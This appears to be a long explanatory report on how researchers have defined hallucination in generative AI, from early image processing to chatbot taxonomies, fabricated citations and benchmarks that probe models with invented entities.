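# What counts as a hallucination in generative AI: factual error, fabrication, failure to follow instructions, and the disputed cases of faulty reasoning and overconfidence

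## The question and the terms it needs

In generative AI, the family of computer systems that produce text, images or sound, a "hallucination" is, loosely, output that looks correct but is wrong. Most people encounter the word in a simple version of that sense, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, which puts it in parentheses after "false statements". Researchers use the word more broadly and agree less on its meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) lists the failures that the literature calls hallucinations: factual inaccuracies, departures from a supplied text, inconsistent reasoning and uncertain answers. In medical imaging, definitions also vary and sometimes contradict each other, according to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*.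 The definition matters to anyone who reads a published hallucination rate because it determines which outputs are counted.

In one case from the debate over the definition, a user gives a model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summarization, where the output has to match the text it condenses, may call this a hallucination because the reply contradicts the passage. A researcher who works on question answering may see nothing wrong with it, since Holmes never existed. The two can agree on all the facts and still differ over what to check the reply against. This report uses the term "reference" for whatever an output is checked against.

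### The word in psychology

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus. Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves (2015), in *Hallucinations and related concepts*, credit the French psychiatrist Esquirol with introducing the term to the field. For Esquirol, a hallucinating person had "a thorough conviction of the perception of a sensation" while no external object was acting on the senses. In an illusion, the object is real but the person misreads it. The medical article *Hallucinations* (1908) gives an example of each: someone who sees a black object go past in an empty street is hallucinating, while someone who sees a piece of black cloth blow past and takes it for a dog has an illusion.

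Psychiatrists have also disagreed about what the word means. Esquirol thought that the patient only believes they are perceiving something, while later writers such as Jaspers treated the hallucination as a perception in its own right.

Computer scientists borrowed the word, first for something useful in image processing and only later for errors in text. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, explain that a hallucination feels real to the person who has it. Faulty machine text similarly reads as fluent and natural, as if it were based on something, and readers don't easily notice the fault at first glance. But computer scientists did not keep the distinction between hallucination and illusion. One of the hallucinated summaries that Ji and colleagues give as examples changes the approval of the first Ebola vaccine from 2019, the year in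 the source article, to 2021. This looks more like an illusion, because it distorts something that is in the source. Another summary adds that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source does not mention.

A language model's error resembles a human hallucination only from the reader's point of view. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". The psychiatry researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree that a language model's mistakes involve no perception. They think the comparison fits speech recognition better, where a program turns sound into text and sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke. There, the output at least departs from an external signal, although the program does not hear in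 the human sense. No chatbot reply therefore meets the psychological definition, so that definition cannot help decide whether the reply about Holmes counts as a hallucination.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. A textbook chapter that Stanford University hosts works through the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model receives the question, and "Charles" comes out as a likely continuation; with "Charles" now part of the text, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next token. Longer replies come about in the same way, each token depending on the prompt (the text the user supplies) and on the tokens already produced. In symbols, for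 a reply made of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on:

P(reply | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

The system can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws at random, the same prompt may produce different replies. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

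Kalai and colleagues argue against blaming such errors on the one-token-at-a-time procedure, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. The procedure does explain why a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. The same computation produces both, and a high probability for a token does not establish that the sentence is true.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. During pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, developers run huge amounts of text through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This process stores a lot of information about the world in the weights. Developers then train the model further so that it follows requests instead of only continuing text.

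A model can therefore draw information from two sources, its weights and the prompt, which includes anything the surrounding system adds, such as web search results. In the Holmes case, the address comes from the prompt, and the information that Holmes is fictional comes from the weights. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model's internal knowledge stays as it was when training ended, so the two sources can also conflict when an answer in the weights has gone out of date and a newer document in the prompt has the current one.

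"Knowledge" is a term of convenience here. As Kim and colleagues concede, nobody can verify from outside whether a model has a given fact. An observer can see only whether some prompt produces the right answer.

### Claims and the four references

Most replies are partly right, so it helps to break them into claims, which are single statements that can each be checked on their own. Huang and colleagues give an example sentence that makes two claims, that Thomas Edison "developed the first practical telephone and invented the light bulb". Alexander Graham Bell developed the first practical telephone. The light bulb claim is also wrong, though more arguably, since Edison improved on earlier designs. The example therefore has two errors if we count false claims, but only one if we count false sentences.

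Researchers check output against four kinds of reference.

The oldest term in work on generated text is "source", the material the model has to work from, which depends on the task. In summarization, the source is the text to be condensed. For a program that writes match reports from statistics, it is a table of numbers. In a dialogue system, it is the earlier conversation, any background documents, or both. Ji and colleagues also found that work on question answering mostly took world knowledge as its source, which explains much of the split over Holmes. Some authors extend the term to the model's training text, which no user has seen.

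A source can be wrong, so checking a reply against the source is different from checking it against the facts of the world. Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with whatever the user or the system supplied. A reply can have either without the other. The reply about Holmes is factual but unfaithful to the passage.

The user's instruction is also supplied to the model, but it mostly specifies an action, whereas a source provides information. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the user asks the model to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model answers that the capital of France is Paris. The answer is true, but it isn't the translation the user asked for, and fact-checking would not detect that failure.

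Finally, a reader can check whether an output is consistent with itself, without consulting an outside source. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a later step may not follow from an earlier one. In another example from Huang and colleagues, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8, but then divides both sides by 2 and gets x = 3.

A model may also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. The birthday prompt called for this reply. A hedged answer such as "I am not sure, but maybe 15 June" is different because it still contains a date that is right or wrong. Kim and colleagues classify both as expressed uncertainty. A vague but safe answer falls between the two. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true reply about Kalai's birthday, but Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to give a specific date.

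### One request and five faulty replies

An invented example illustrates these terms. A user gives a model a note recording that a clinic treated 240 patients in March and 300 in April. The user asks for one sentence in Spanish that gives the percentage growth and cites a published study on clinic growth, if the model can identify one.

April had 60 more patients than March, and 60 ÷ 240 = 0.25, so the right figure is 25%. An acceptable reply would be *La clínica creció un 25 % de marzo a abril, y no conozco ningún estudio publicado sobre el tema* ("The clinic grew by 25% from March to April, and I know of no published study on the subject"). The second half is an abstention, which the user allowed by writing "if". Refusing to calculate the percentage would also be an abstention, but a pointless one, because both numbers are in the note.

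Now suppose five replies that go wrong, each with a different fault planted in it.

| The reply | What is wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the number of patients in April at 320 | The note has 300 | Contradiction of the source |
| Gives 25%, then adds that the World Health Organization dates from 1962 | The organization dates from 1948 | Factual error |
| Gives 25% and cites a study, with authors and a journal, that nobody ever wrote | There is no such study | Fabrication |
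| Gives 25% and mentions no study, in a correct English sentence | The user asked for Spanish | Instruction failure |
| Divides 60 by 300 and gives 20% | Growth is relative to March, so the divisor should be 240 | Reasoning error |

The choice of reference changes what a checker can see. Someone who has only the note will catch the 320 at once. The same person can establish that the World Health Organization is not in the note, but not that the date is false; the true date, 1948, would be just as absent. To find that error one has to look outside. One has to look outside for the study as well, and the search is harder, because there is no real study whose details could be set beside the false ones. The English reply passes both checks, since everything in it is true and agrees with the note. (A strict reader might add that nobody asked about the World Health Organization, which would make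 that reply an instruction failure too.)

The 20% is hard to classify. In the version above, the model has both patient numbers right and does the division correctly, but it chooses the wrong number to divide by. If the reply gave only "20%" and showed no working, the reader couldn't tell whether the model had made that reasoning error or had misread April's figure as 288, which is exactly 20% more than 240. A model can also reason correctly from a misread source, as when it misreads April's figure as 320 and calculates growth of 33%.

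Agreement with the note also doesn't guarantee that a reply is true. If a clerk mistyped the April figure and the clinic treated 310 people, growth was about 29%, so the model reply in Spanish is false even though it is faithful to the note.

A model can commit any of the five faults with or without hedging. It can state flatly that April had 320 patients, or write that it believes there were 320 but is not certain, and the number is equally wrong. Kim and colleagues treat the certainty a model expresses as a second axis on which definitions of hallucination differ. Some definitions require only that the wrong output be fluent, while the strictest include only errors that the model states with unwarranted certainty.

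Overconfidence means stating an answer with more certainty than its chance of being right warrants. It does not add a sixth row to the table, and one reply is rarely enough to show it. A forecaster who is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets ten wrong has judged those chances well. A correct answer can also be overconfident. If the model in the birthday test had picked the right day by luck, at odds of about 1 in 365, and stated it as flatly as the other three, every claim in the reply would have been true, but the certainty would have been just as baseless.

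## How the meaning widened, from image processing to chatbots

### Detail added on purpose

Computer scientists first used "hallucination" for something they wanted a program to do. In the doctoral thesis *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) tried to build a neural network that would clean up images of fingerprints. Matching two prints depends on small features called minutiae, mostly points where a ridge ends or splits. Noise in the image adds false minutiae, for example where a sweat pore leaves a hole in a ridge.

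Mjolsness planned the network in two stages. First it had to turn random input into a clean pattern of stripes like the ridges of a fingerprint. Each unit repeatedly updated its value in response to the units connected to it until the pattern settled, and Mjolsness chose the connections so that the settled patterns would look like ridges. In the second stage, the network would take in a noisy fingerprint and clean it up.

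Mjolsness used "hallucination" for the stage that took random input. The only test of its output was whether it looked like a fingerprint, and a successful result was a print that belonged to no real finger. In the cleaning stage, the output also had to agree with the input. That stage worked on one-dimensional slices of idealized prints but not on whole images.

Ji and colleagues credit the term to Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade, but Mjolsness had used it 14 years earlier. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) describes a program for enlarging the tiny faces that surveillance cameras record. The program makes a face four to eight times larger in each direction, which gives it 16 to 64 times as many pixels. The small image alone can't determine the large one, because each of its pixels is the average of a block of pixels in the large image, and many different blocks have the same average.

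The program fills this gap with detail from photographs of other people. For each point in the new image, it finds the training photograph that best matches the input at that point when both are equally coarse, and it copies that photograph's fine changes in brightness. It then looks for the large image that makes this sum as small as possible:

−ln P(small image | large image) − ln P(large image)

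The left term grows when the large image, shrunk again, doesn't match the input, and the right term grows when the fine detail differs from what the program copied from other faces. Baker and Kanade write that "the additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated."

Unlike the fingerprint patterns, each face had an original to compare it with, because Baker and Kanade had made the small images by shrinking real photographs. They used 596 photographs of 278 people and tested the program on 100 of them. With about 5,000 training samples, including slightly shifted copies of the photographs, the program came closer to the original on almost every face than ordinary interpolation, which fills in new pixels smoothly from their neighbours. On 50 other pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, the program did worse than interpolation because it added facial detail to things that were not faces.

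The program recovered eyebrows and lips from three slightly shifted copies of a face only 12 pixels wide and 16 high, though the copies held little evidence for these features. Baker and Kanade remarked that "no new information has been added" by the enlargement, but they expected people who saw the enlarged face to feel much more confident in saying whether they had met the person before.

In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), the same two researchers called their method "a hallucination or recogstruction algorithm", the second term combining "recognition" and "reconstruction". Other image researchers used "hallucination" for filling in missing parts of pictures and for generating new ones. All of them designed their programs to produce plausible detail beyond the evidence.

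### Text that came loose from its source

An early example with text comes from Karpathy (2015), a blog post about recurrent neural networks, an older design for language models. Andrej Karpathy trained such networks to produce text one character at a time. One produced a link to a page that did not exist, and Karpathy wrote that the model had hallucinated it. Like Mjolsness's stripes, the link had the right form but did not correspond to anything real. A reader could, however, discover the error by checking whether the page existed.

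Karpathy's network had no source text to follow. A translation program always has one, and researchers had already used the word in the 2000s for failures of statistical translation programs, the generation before neural networks. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". (Later papers cite the same work as Lee et al.)

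To provoke such translations, they took sentences that a system had translated well, inserted one extra token at the beginning, at or near the end, or at a random place in the middle, and ran the translation again. They scored the new version with an adjusted form of BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a comparison translation. They counted a score of 0.01 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a hallucination. One extra token should hardly change a translation, so a score that low suggests that the output no longer reflects the source sentence.

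Inserting a common word at the beginning triggered hallucinations most reliably, according to Phanxuan Phuc's summary of the experiments. The researchers also tested a very small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The transformer hallucinated much less than their main model, but the insertions still caused hallucinations about 15% of the time on average.

The researchers were looking for inputs that would break the system, so that 15% is not an error rate for ordinary translation. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) points out that hallucinations are infrequent when a system translates naturally occurring text. This is partly why so much of the research used altered sentences. The threshold was also very strict. A translation with one wrong name or date would not count, because it would still share most of its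 words with the comparison text.

Later work kept this narrow sense for a while. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) places hallucinations at the extreme end of translation failures and describes two kinds that occur without any inserted word. Detached output has nothing to do with the source, even if it reads well, while oscillatory output repeats the same phrase.

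By 2022 the boundary was less clear. According to Ji and colleagues, most translation researchers still required a complete break with the source, but the examples in their survey are much milder. The source is a Chinese sentence meaning that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday. One hallucinated translation says that Jerry didn't go to the bookstore, and another says that Michael went there happily with a friend. Both are still about going to the bookstore. If changing a name or adding a friend is enough to make a translation a hallucination, it is hard to distinguish hallucinations from ordinary mistranslations.

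Meanwhile, researchers working on images had also begun to use the word for a fault. An image-captioning program writes a sentence about a picture, and Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) called it a hallucination when the sentence names an object that the picture does not contain. For instance, a program might mention a fork in its caption for a picture that shows only a plate. Researchers on object detection used the word in a similar way for objects that a program reports where one would expect them, though they are not there.

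The captioning program adds the fork in much the same way that Baker and Kanade's program adds eyebrows. Each fills in what usually goes with the things it can detect. This helps someone who enlarges a blurred face and wants the likely eyebrows, but it can mislead someone who reads a caption to learn what is on the table.

### Why a true statement could be a hallucination

Summarization researchers developed this comparison with a source in more detail, mostly by studying abstractive summarization, in which a program writes new sentences instead of copying them from the text. Drawing on Maynez and colleagues (2020) and related work, Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into two types. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic hallucinations are statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The summary that changed the Ebola vaccine's approval date from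 2019 to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and the one that added Chinese vaccine trials contains an extrinsic one.

The same test works when the source is not a text. In another of their examples, a program writes a basketball report from a table of statistics. The table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses, but the program writes 18 and 4, which is intrinsic. The program also writes that Houston has won six of its last seven games. This is extrinsic, because the table covers a single game and can neither confirm nor contradict the claim. In a conversation about tennis, a program given a text that names Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal writes that it admires "Roger Nadal". Ji and colleagues class this as intrinsic.

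The test requires only the claim and the source, so it makes no difference whether Houston had really won six of seven. In one example, a program receives a hotel's name and price range and produces a sentence that also places the hotel in San Diego. The sentence is an extrinsic hallucination even if it is true, because the input didn't include a location.

There were reasons to count even true additions as hallucinations, though this sounds strange to anyone who knows the word from news about chatbots. People who read a summary of a medical record assume that everything in it comes from the record, so a true addition misleads them about its source. Ji and colleagues report that researchers tolerate very little hallucination in summaries and in reports written from data, where the whole task is to convey the source, but tolerate more in open conversation, where a program should also be engaging.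 A checker who has only the source also can't tell a true addition from a false one, so most researchers treated all additions with caution.

One objection is that additions to the source can be useful. Ji and colleagues grant that a true addition may supply background and make a summary more informative. Cao and colleagues titled a paper "Hallucinated but Factual!", which would be a contradiction in the everyday sense of the word but describes an ordinary kind of output if hallucination means content the source doesn't support.

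The definition also covers some output that few people would now call a hallucination. With the right prompt, some language models can reproduce real telephone numbers and email addresses from their training text. Ji and colleagues count this as a form of hallucination because the private data does not appear in the source the user supplied. Yet the data is accurate, which is why reproducing it breaches privacy.

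Human writers also add information that their sources do not support. Developers train summarizers on pairs of source texts and finished summaries, which they often collect by simple rules. Ji and colleagues note that the finished texts collected this way may contain information missing from the source. For example, a sports journalist writing from a table of statistics might mention a winning streak from memory. The streak is extrinsic to the table, but people wouldn't normally say that the journalist hallucinated it.

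Researchers also used "factual" in different senses. Maynez and colleagues distinguished factuality from faithfulness to the source, while Dong and colleagues treated the source as the standard of fact, so they counted any faithful summary as factual. A summary that repeats an error in its source is therefore factual by Dong's definition but not by Maynez's. Ji and colleagues follow Maynez because they found the distinction clearer.

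### From the source to the world

Ji and colleagues define hallucination in language programs generally as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which they call the most inclusive and standard definition. The word "nonsensical" makes the definition less dependent on a source, since a reader can recognize a phrase repeated twenty times as nonsense without seeing the original. The rest of the definition assumes there is a source, as there was for most of the programs in their survey. The survey dates from 2022, before ChatGPT, and covers programs that each did one job, such as translating or summarizing.

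Question answering did not fit so well, because a user may supply only the question. When world knowledge was treated as the source instead, an "intrinsic hallucination", which had meant a contradiction of the supplied source, became a plain factual error. In Ji and colleagues' example, a program describes the Dow Jones Industrial Average as an index of 30 major US stock indexes, when it is an index of the shares of 30 companies. This answer contradicts nothing in the question. The "extrinsic" type now covered few cases, because it was limited to claims that nobody could check against the whole of the world's knowledge.

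When Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned that the system was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". This definition does not compare the output with a source, so it includes a false statement copied faithfully from a bad source but excludes a true detail that a summarizer adds. It also requires confidence, so a false statement that the chatbot offers as a guess would not count. Strictly, an oscillating translation would not count either, because it states hardly anything that could be true or false.

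In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, with a warning that such models are "prone to hallucinate text". In one draft, Galactica cited a nonexistent paper and attributed it to a real researcher in the field. Meta withdrew the model after two days. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and news organizations soon began calling its mistakes hallucinations.

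News outlets and OpenAI did not all mean the same thing by "hallucination" in 2023. In February, The Verge explained it as "making up information", which suits an invented paper better than a date that is off by a year. In May, CNBC wrote about models "fabricating information entirely, but behaving as if spouting facts". OpenAI used the word that month for inventing facts when uncertain, and also for "a model's logical mistakes". The Cambridge Dictionary added a sense for AI the same year. By then, most people who used the word for a chatbot were checking its statements against the facts, though many researchers still checked output against a source.

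### A taxonomy for chatbots

Huang and colleagues combined both comparisons in one scheme and added others in a survey released in 2023 and later published in a journal. They call output a factuality hallucination if it conflicts with real-world facts or if nobody can verify it. They call it a faithfulness hallucination if it departs from what the user asked for or supplied, or if it is inconsistent with itself. The table lists all their types with their examples, slightly shortened.

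| Class | Type | The model's output | The fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality: contradiction | Entity error | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone | It was Alexander Graham Bell |
| Factuality: contradiction | Relation error | Edison invented the light bulb | Edison improved earlier designs |
| Factuality: fabrication | Unverifiable | Building the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the Parisian tiger | There is no evidence that such an animal ever existed |
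| Factuality: fabrication | Overclaim | People widely recognize the tower's construction as the start of the global green architecture movement | The movement has many roots, and no such consensus exists |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | The capital of France is Paris | The user wanted the question translated into Spanish |
| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | The Nile rises in the mountain ranges of central Africa | The text to be summarized gives the Great Lakes region |
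| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | 2x = 8, so x = 3 | The last step does not follow |

It is not always clear which of these types an error belongs to. Huang and colleagues treat the telephone claim as an entity error because it names the wrong person, and the light bulb claim as a relation error because Edison worked on the light bulb but did not invent it. But Edison also worked on the telephone and designed a better transmitter for it. A checker could correct the telephone claim by changing the name to Bell or by changing "developed the first" to "improved", and the type of error depends on which correction the checker chooses.

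Overclaims fit oddly under fabrication. The Parisian tiger is an invention, but the Eiffel Tower and green architecture both exist, and the output only exaggerates the link between them. The two main classes can also overlap. The sentence about the Nile contradicts the text in the prompt, and if it is also factually false, it belongs in both classes. The equation example also causes some confusion, because the survey's main text presents x = 4 as the faulty answer, although it is the correct solution.

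A true statement that the source does not support is harder to place in the scheme. Ji and colleagues called a statement extrinsic if the source could neither support nor contradict it. Huang and colleagues call it extrinsic only if external knowledge bases can't verify it either, so a true addition that can be confirmed in an encyclopedia would no longer qualify. Their example of context inconsistency doesn't cover it either, because the sentence about the Nile contradicts its source.

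Yet elsewhere in the survey they do count an addition of this kind. A news item mentions a "Dr. Kim" who has published a paper on quantum computing, and the model's summary refers to "Dr. Kim from South Korea". Huang and colleagues mark the summary as a hallucination because the model inferred a nationality from a surname. Dr. Kim may well be South Korean, but that would not change their verdict. The examples therefore still follow the older rule about unsupported additions, although the definitions no longer state it clearly.

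Huang and colleagues widened the meaning of "hallucination" because the programs had changed. Translation programs always translate, so nobody needed a category for one that answered a question it was given to translate. A chatbot takes on whatever task the user sets, often without any source text. Huang and colleagues argue that its hallucinations are mostly false statements of fact, which a definition based on one task's source text misses. They add that users now expect a model to follow their instructions and be consistent. They also wanted their categories to match how people were already using the word.

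This is a good argument for including false statements that have no source to contradict, but a weaker one for the other additions. Users care whether a chatbot follows instructions and does algebra correctly, but they also care whether it is fast or polite, and people don't call a slow reply a hallucination. Counting an ignored instruction as a hallucination requires showing that it resembles a false statement in some way that matters, and the change in how people use the programs doesn't show that. Huang and colleagues do limit the category by excluding replies that depart from an instruction for safety reasons, as when a model refuses a dangerous request.

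Huang and colleagues describe a survey by Zhang and colleagues (2023) as the closest to their own. It has only three types of hallucination: input-conflicting, context-conflicting and fact-conflicting. The two surveys' labels are easy to confuse because they use "context" differently. Zhang and colleagues use it for what the model has already written, so a context conflict is a reply that contradicts itself. Huang and colleagues use it for material that the user or the system supplies, such as the text about the Nile. Zhang and colleagues would call a departure from that text an input conflict, and they put ignored instructions in the same group.

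How many of the five faulty replies about the clinic's growth are hallucinations depends on the definition. The faults were a count of 320 patients, a wrong founding date, an invented study, the use of English instead of Spanish, and a growth rate of 20%. By the translation researchers' 2018 standard, none of the replies is a hallucination, because each is still recognizably about the clinic. By Ji and colleagues' definition, four are, because the 320 contradicts the note, the founding date and the study are absent from it, and the 20% conflicts with what its figures imply. Four also qualify under Meta's definition, provided the model states them confidently, and all five qualify under Huang and colleagues' scheme.

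The hallucination rate for the same five replies is therefore 0%, 80% or 100%. The two 80% results also measure different things. If the reply had given the correct founding date, 1948, Meta's count would drop to three, but Ji and colleagues' would stay at four because the note still wouldn't contain the date.

The total also doesn't show which faults occurred, though each takes a different check to find. A clinic that wants to use the model for its records needs to know how often the model misstates a patient count. An overall rate of 100% wouldn't show whether that happened in one reply or in all five.

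## Factual error and fabrication

Among the faulty replies about the clinic, the wrong founding date for the World Health Organization is a factual error, meaning a false claim about something that exists. The invented study is a fabrication, because no such study exists. "Fabrication" usually suggests an intent to deceive, but here it does not.

The difference affects how a reader can check the reply. A reader can look up the date, but can only search for the study, find nothing and conclude that it probably doesn't exist. That conclusion is safer when the catalogue is more complete. Programmers install most shared Python code from a public registry, and a package that isn't listed there can't be installed from it. Catalogues of scholarly papers have gaps, and some court decisions are available only in paid databases, so failing to find a paper or decision is weaker evidence that it doesn't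 exist.

Sometimes a reader can disprove a fabrication directly, even though no source lists the events that never happened. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe a supposedly famous meeting between the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche and the engineer James Watt. The two could not have met, because Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born.

### Citations that are partly real

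Fabrication is often partial. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, describes a reference that gives the title and venue of a real publication but gets every author wrong, naming other prominent people in the field instead. The study counts the reference as hallucinated.

*Paper Pilot* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.2 drafted parts of scientific manuscripts, including subtopics for which it had no supporting evidence. The model produced 135 distinct citations, and the study counts 34 of them as fabricated. Seven of these had an identifier (a paper's catalogue number) that did not exist, and the other 27 had a real identifier but the wrong authors or year. One of the 27, "Kwiatkowska et al., 2011", had the identifier of an unrelated bioinformatics paper. The fabrication rate is 25% by the study's definition and 5% if only nonexistent identifiers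 count.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) separates fabricated references from incorrect ones that a reader can still trace to a real paper. Models in the study often produced the second kind by giving the correct first author of a real paper and making up the coauthors.

If a citation's title belongs to a real paper that suits the text, replacing the authors' names repairs the reference, and the error is similar to a wrong date. Replacing the names in the Kwiatkowska citation would leave an irrelevant paper in the manuscript, and correcting the identifier instead would require a paper by Kwiatkowska that may not exist.

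The same problem comes up in law. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort the faults they found in real court filings into five types:

- a citation that matches no case;
- a case name attached to another case's citation;
- a wrong page number;
- a quotation that is not in the case;
- a real case that doesn't support the point.

One filing cited *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real US Supreme Court decision, as the source of a sentence about the power of courts to police themselves. The decision does not contain that sentence, so checking only that the case exists would not reveal the error. This is a factual error, because the filing misstates what a real decision contains, and also a fabrication, because the quotation is invented.

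An overclaim is hard to classify for the opposite reason, because it invents nothing. Huang and colleagues' sentence about the Eiffel Tower and the green architecture movement is closer to a factual error than to a fabrication. But a checker can't look up a correct value for it, and has to judge how widely people see the tower as the movement's starting point.

### False but faithful to the training data

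*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) treats factuality as a separate matter from hallucination, which it defines as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the prompt. Under this definition, many false statements are not hallucinations.

In one example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers with the Tokyo games of 2021. By the end of 2024 that was wrong, because Paris had hosted the games that summer. But the answer agrees with the training data, so they call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. If the model had answered Cape Town, which has never hosted the games, it would have hallucinated. In another example, a model is given a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and is asked where they were held according to the document. If it answers Paris,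 that is a hallucination in their scheme, even though the games were in Paris, because the answer contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues, who include Ji, also narrow the term "extrinsic hallucination" from the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues. They add the requirement that the statement be inconsistent with the training data.

Those who distinguish hallucination from factual error give two main arguments. The first is that the two problems need different remedies. Abstaining when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge, while correcting an outdated answer requires newer information. The second is that a model's training data is, at least in principle, a fixed body of text to check outputs against, whereas people dispute what is true. On this view, TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, measures factuality and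 not hallucination, because models learned the misconceptions from human-written training data.

Bang and colleagues do not count output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. This exempts many popular falsehoods, because much of that data comes from the web, where most such falsehoods have some support.

### Testing models on things that do not exist

Bang and colleagues built three tests of extrinsic hallucination, as they define it, and ran them on 13 models from 2024 or earlier. Two of the tests use Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data, on the assumption that most advanced models are trained on it. A language model writes new questions from Wikipedia pages for each round of testing, so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

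The first test has 5,000 questions with short answers, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. When OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted an answer, it was wrong or unverifiable 45% of the time. How to treat questions a model declines is a separate problem that affects every such rate. The second test requires a reply of at least a paragraph, breaks it into claims and checks whether Wikipedia supports each one. On average, Wikipedia supported 71% of GPT-4o's claims and 38% of Mistral Nemo's, the lowest share of any model.

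The remaining test measures fabrication most directly. Bang and colleagues asked models about things that do not exist and counted how often the models treated them as real. They made some of the names by mixing parts of real ones, 2,000 each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked them against databases of real names. Language models invented another 1,950 names for businesses, events and products, and a web search found nothing by those names. For example, the researchers asked about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse.

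The table gives the share of replies that accepted the invented thing as real, for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Mixed species and medicine names | Made-up businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% |

All 13 models accepted the mixed names more often. This may be because a species name built from real Latin parts looks like the many obscure species names that do exist, while a business or product name gives the model less evidence that it is real.

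The Gemma models refused to discuss medicines whether they existed or not, so their refusals do not show that they recognized an invented drug. A Claude model accepted the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* as real, describing it as a flowering species native to Mexico, but added that this was all it could confidently say. Another language model scored the responses and agreed with human judges about 95% of the time.

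The test also departs from the definition behind it. Bang and colleagues define hallucination by a model's training data, but they searched for the invented names in databases and on the web, not in any model's training data. They inferred that a name absent from both must be absent from the training data too. In practice, they checked whether the named thing exists, which is what a test of factuality would check.

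### Searching the training data

Ravichander and colleagues did search training data, although they use the wider definition. They count a claim as a hallucination if it conflicts with established knowledge or if a supplied text doesn't support it. They then ask where the false claim might have come from and sort errors into three types:

- In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
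- In a Type B error, the false claim was in the data, or the model took something there out of context.
- In a Type C error, the data had neither the correct fact nor the false one.

They reserve the word "fabrication" for Type C, a narrower use than the one here. An error can be both Type A and Type B. Their example is training text that includes both accurate articles on Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that put it in Kenya. A model that answers "Kenya" has hallucinated by their definition, but not by Bang and colleagues' definition, because part of the data supports the answer.

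The benchmark has 10,923 prompts in nine tasks, and Ravichander and colleagues used it to collect about 150,000 responses from 14 models, all now old. In six tasks the model should answer, for example by writing a program or a biography. In the other three it should decline because the request assumes something false, such as that Nietzsche and Watt met. Software splits most answers into small units and checks each against a source chosen for the task. For code, the units are package names and the source is the Python registry. GPT-4's error rate ranged from 4% or less, for package names and summaries, to 86%, for yes-or-no questions such as whether 7411 is a prime number. With a range this wide, an average across the nine tasks would be a poor guide to the error rate on any one of them.

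Tracing the errors to the training data gave different results for each subject. When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the data commonly contained the right one, so these were Type A errors. When models described impossible meetings, the data seldom contained a document that mentioned both people, so few of these errors were Type B. Invented package names often occurred in the data, with the share ranging from 28 of 73 names for OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, to 21 of 29 for Llama 3 70B. Some were the names of files in programmers' private projects, and others were the names of parts of larger packages. The models had apparently learned these real names and presented them as packages anyone could install.

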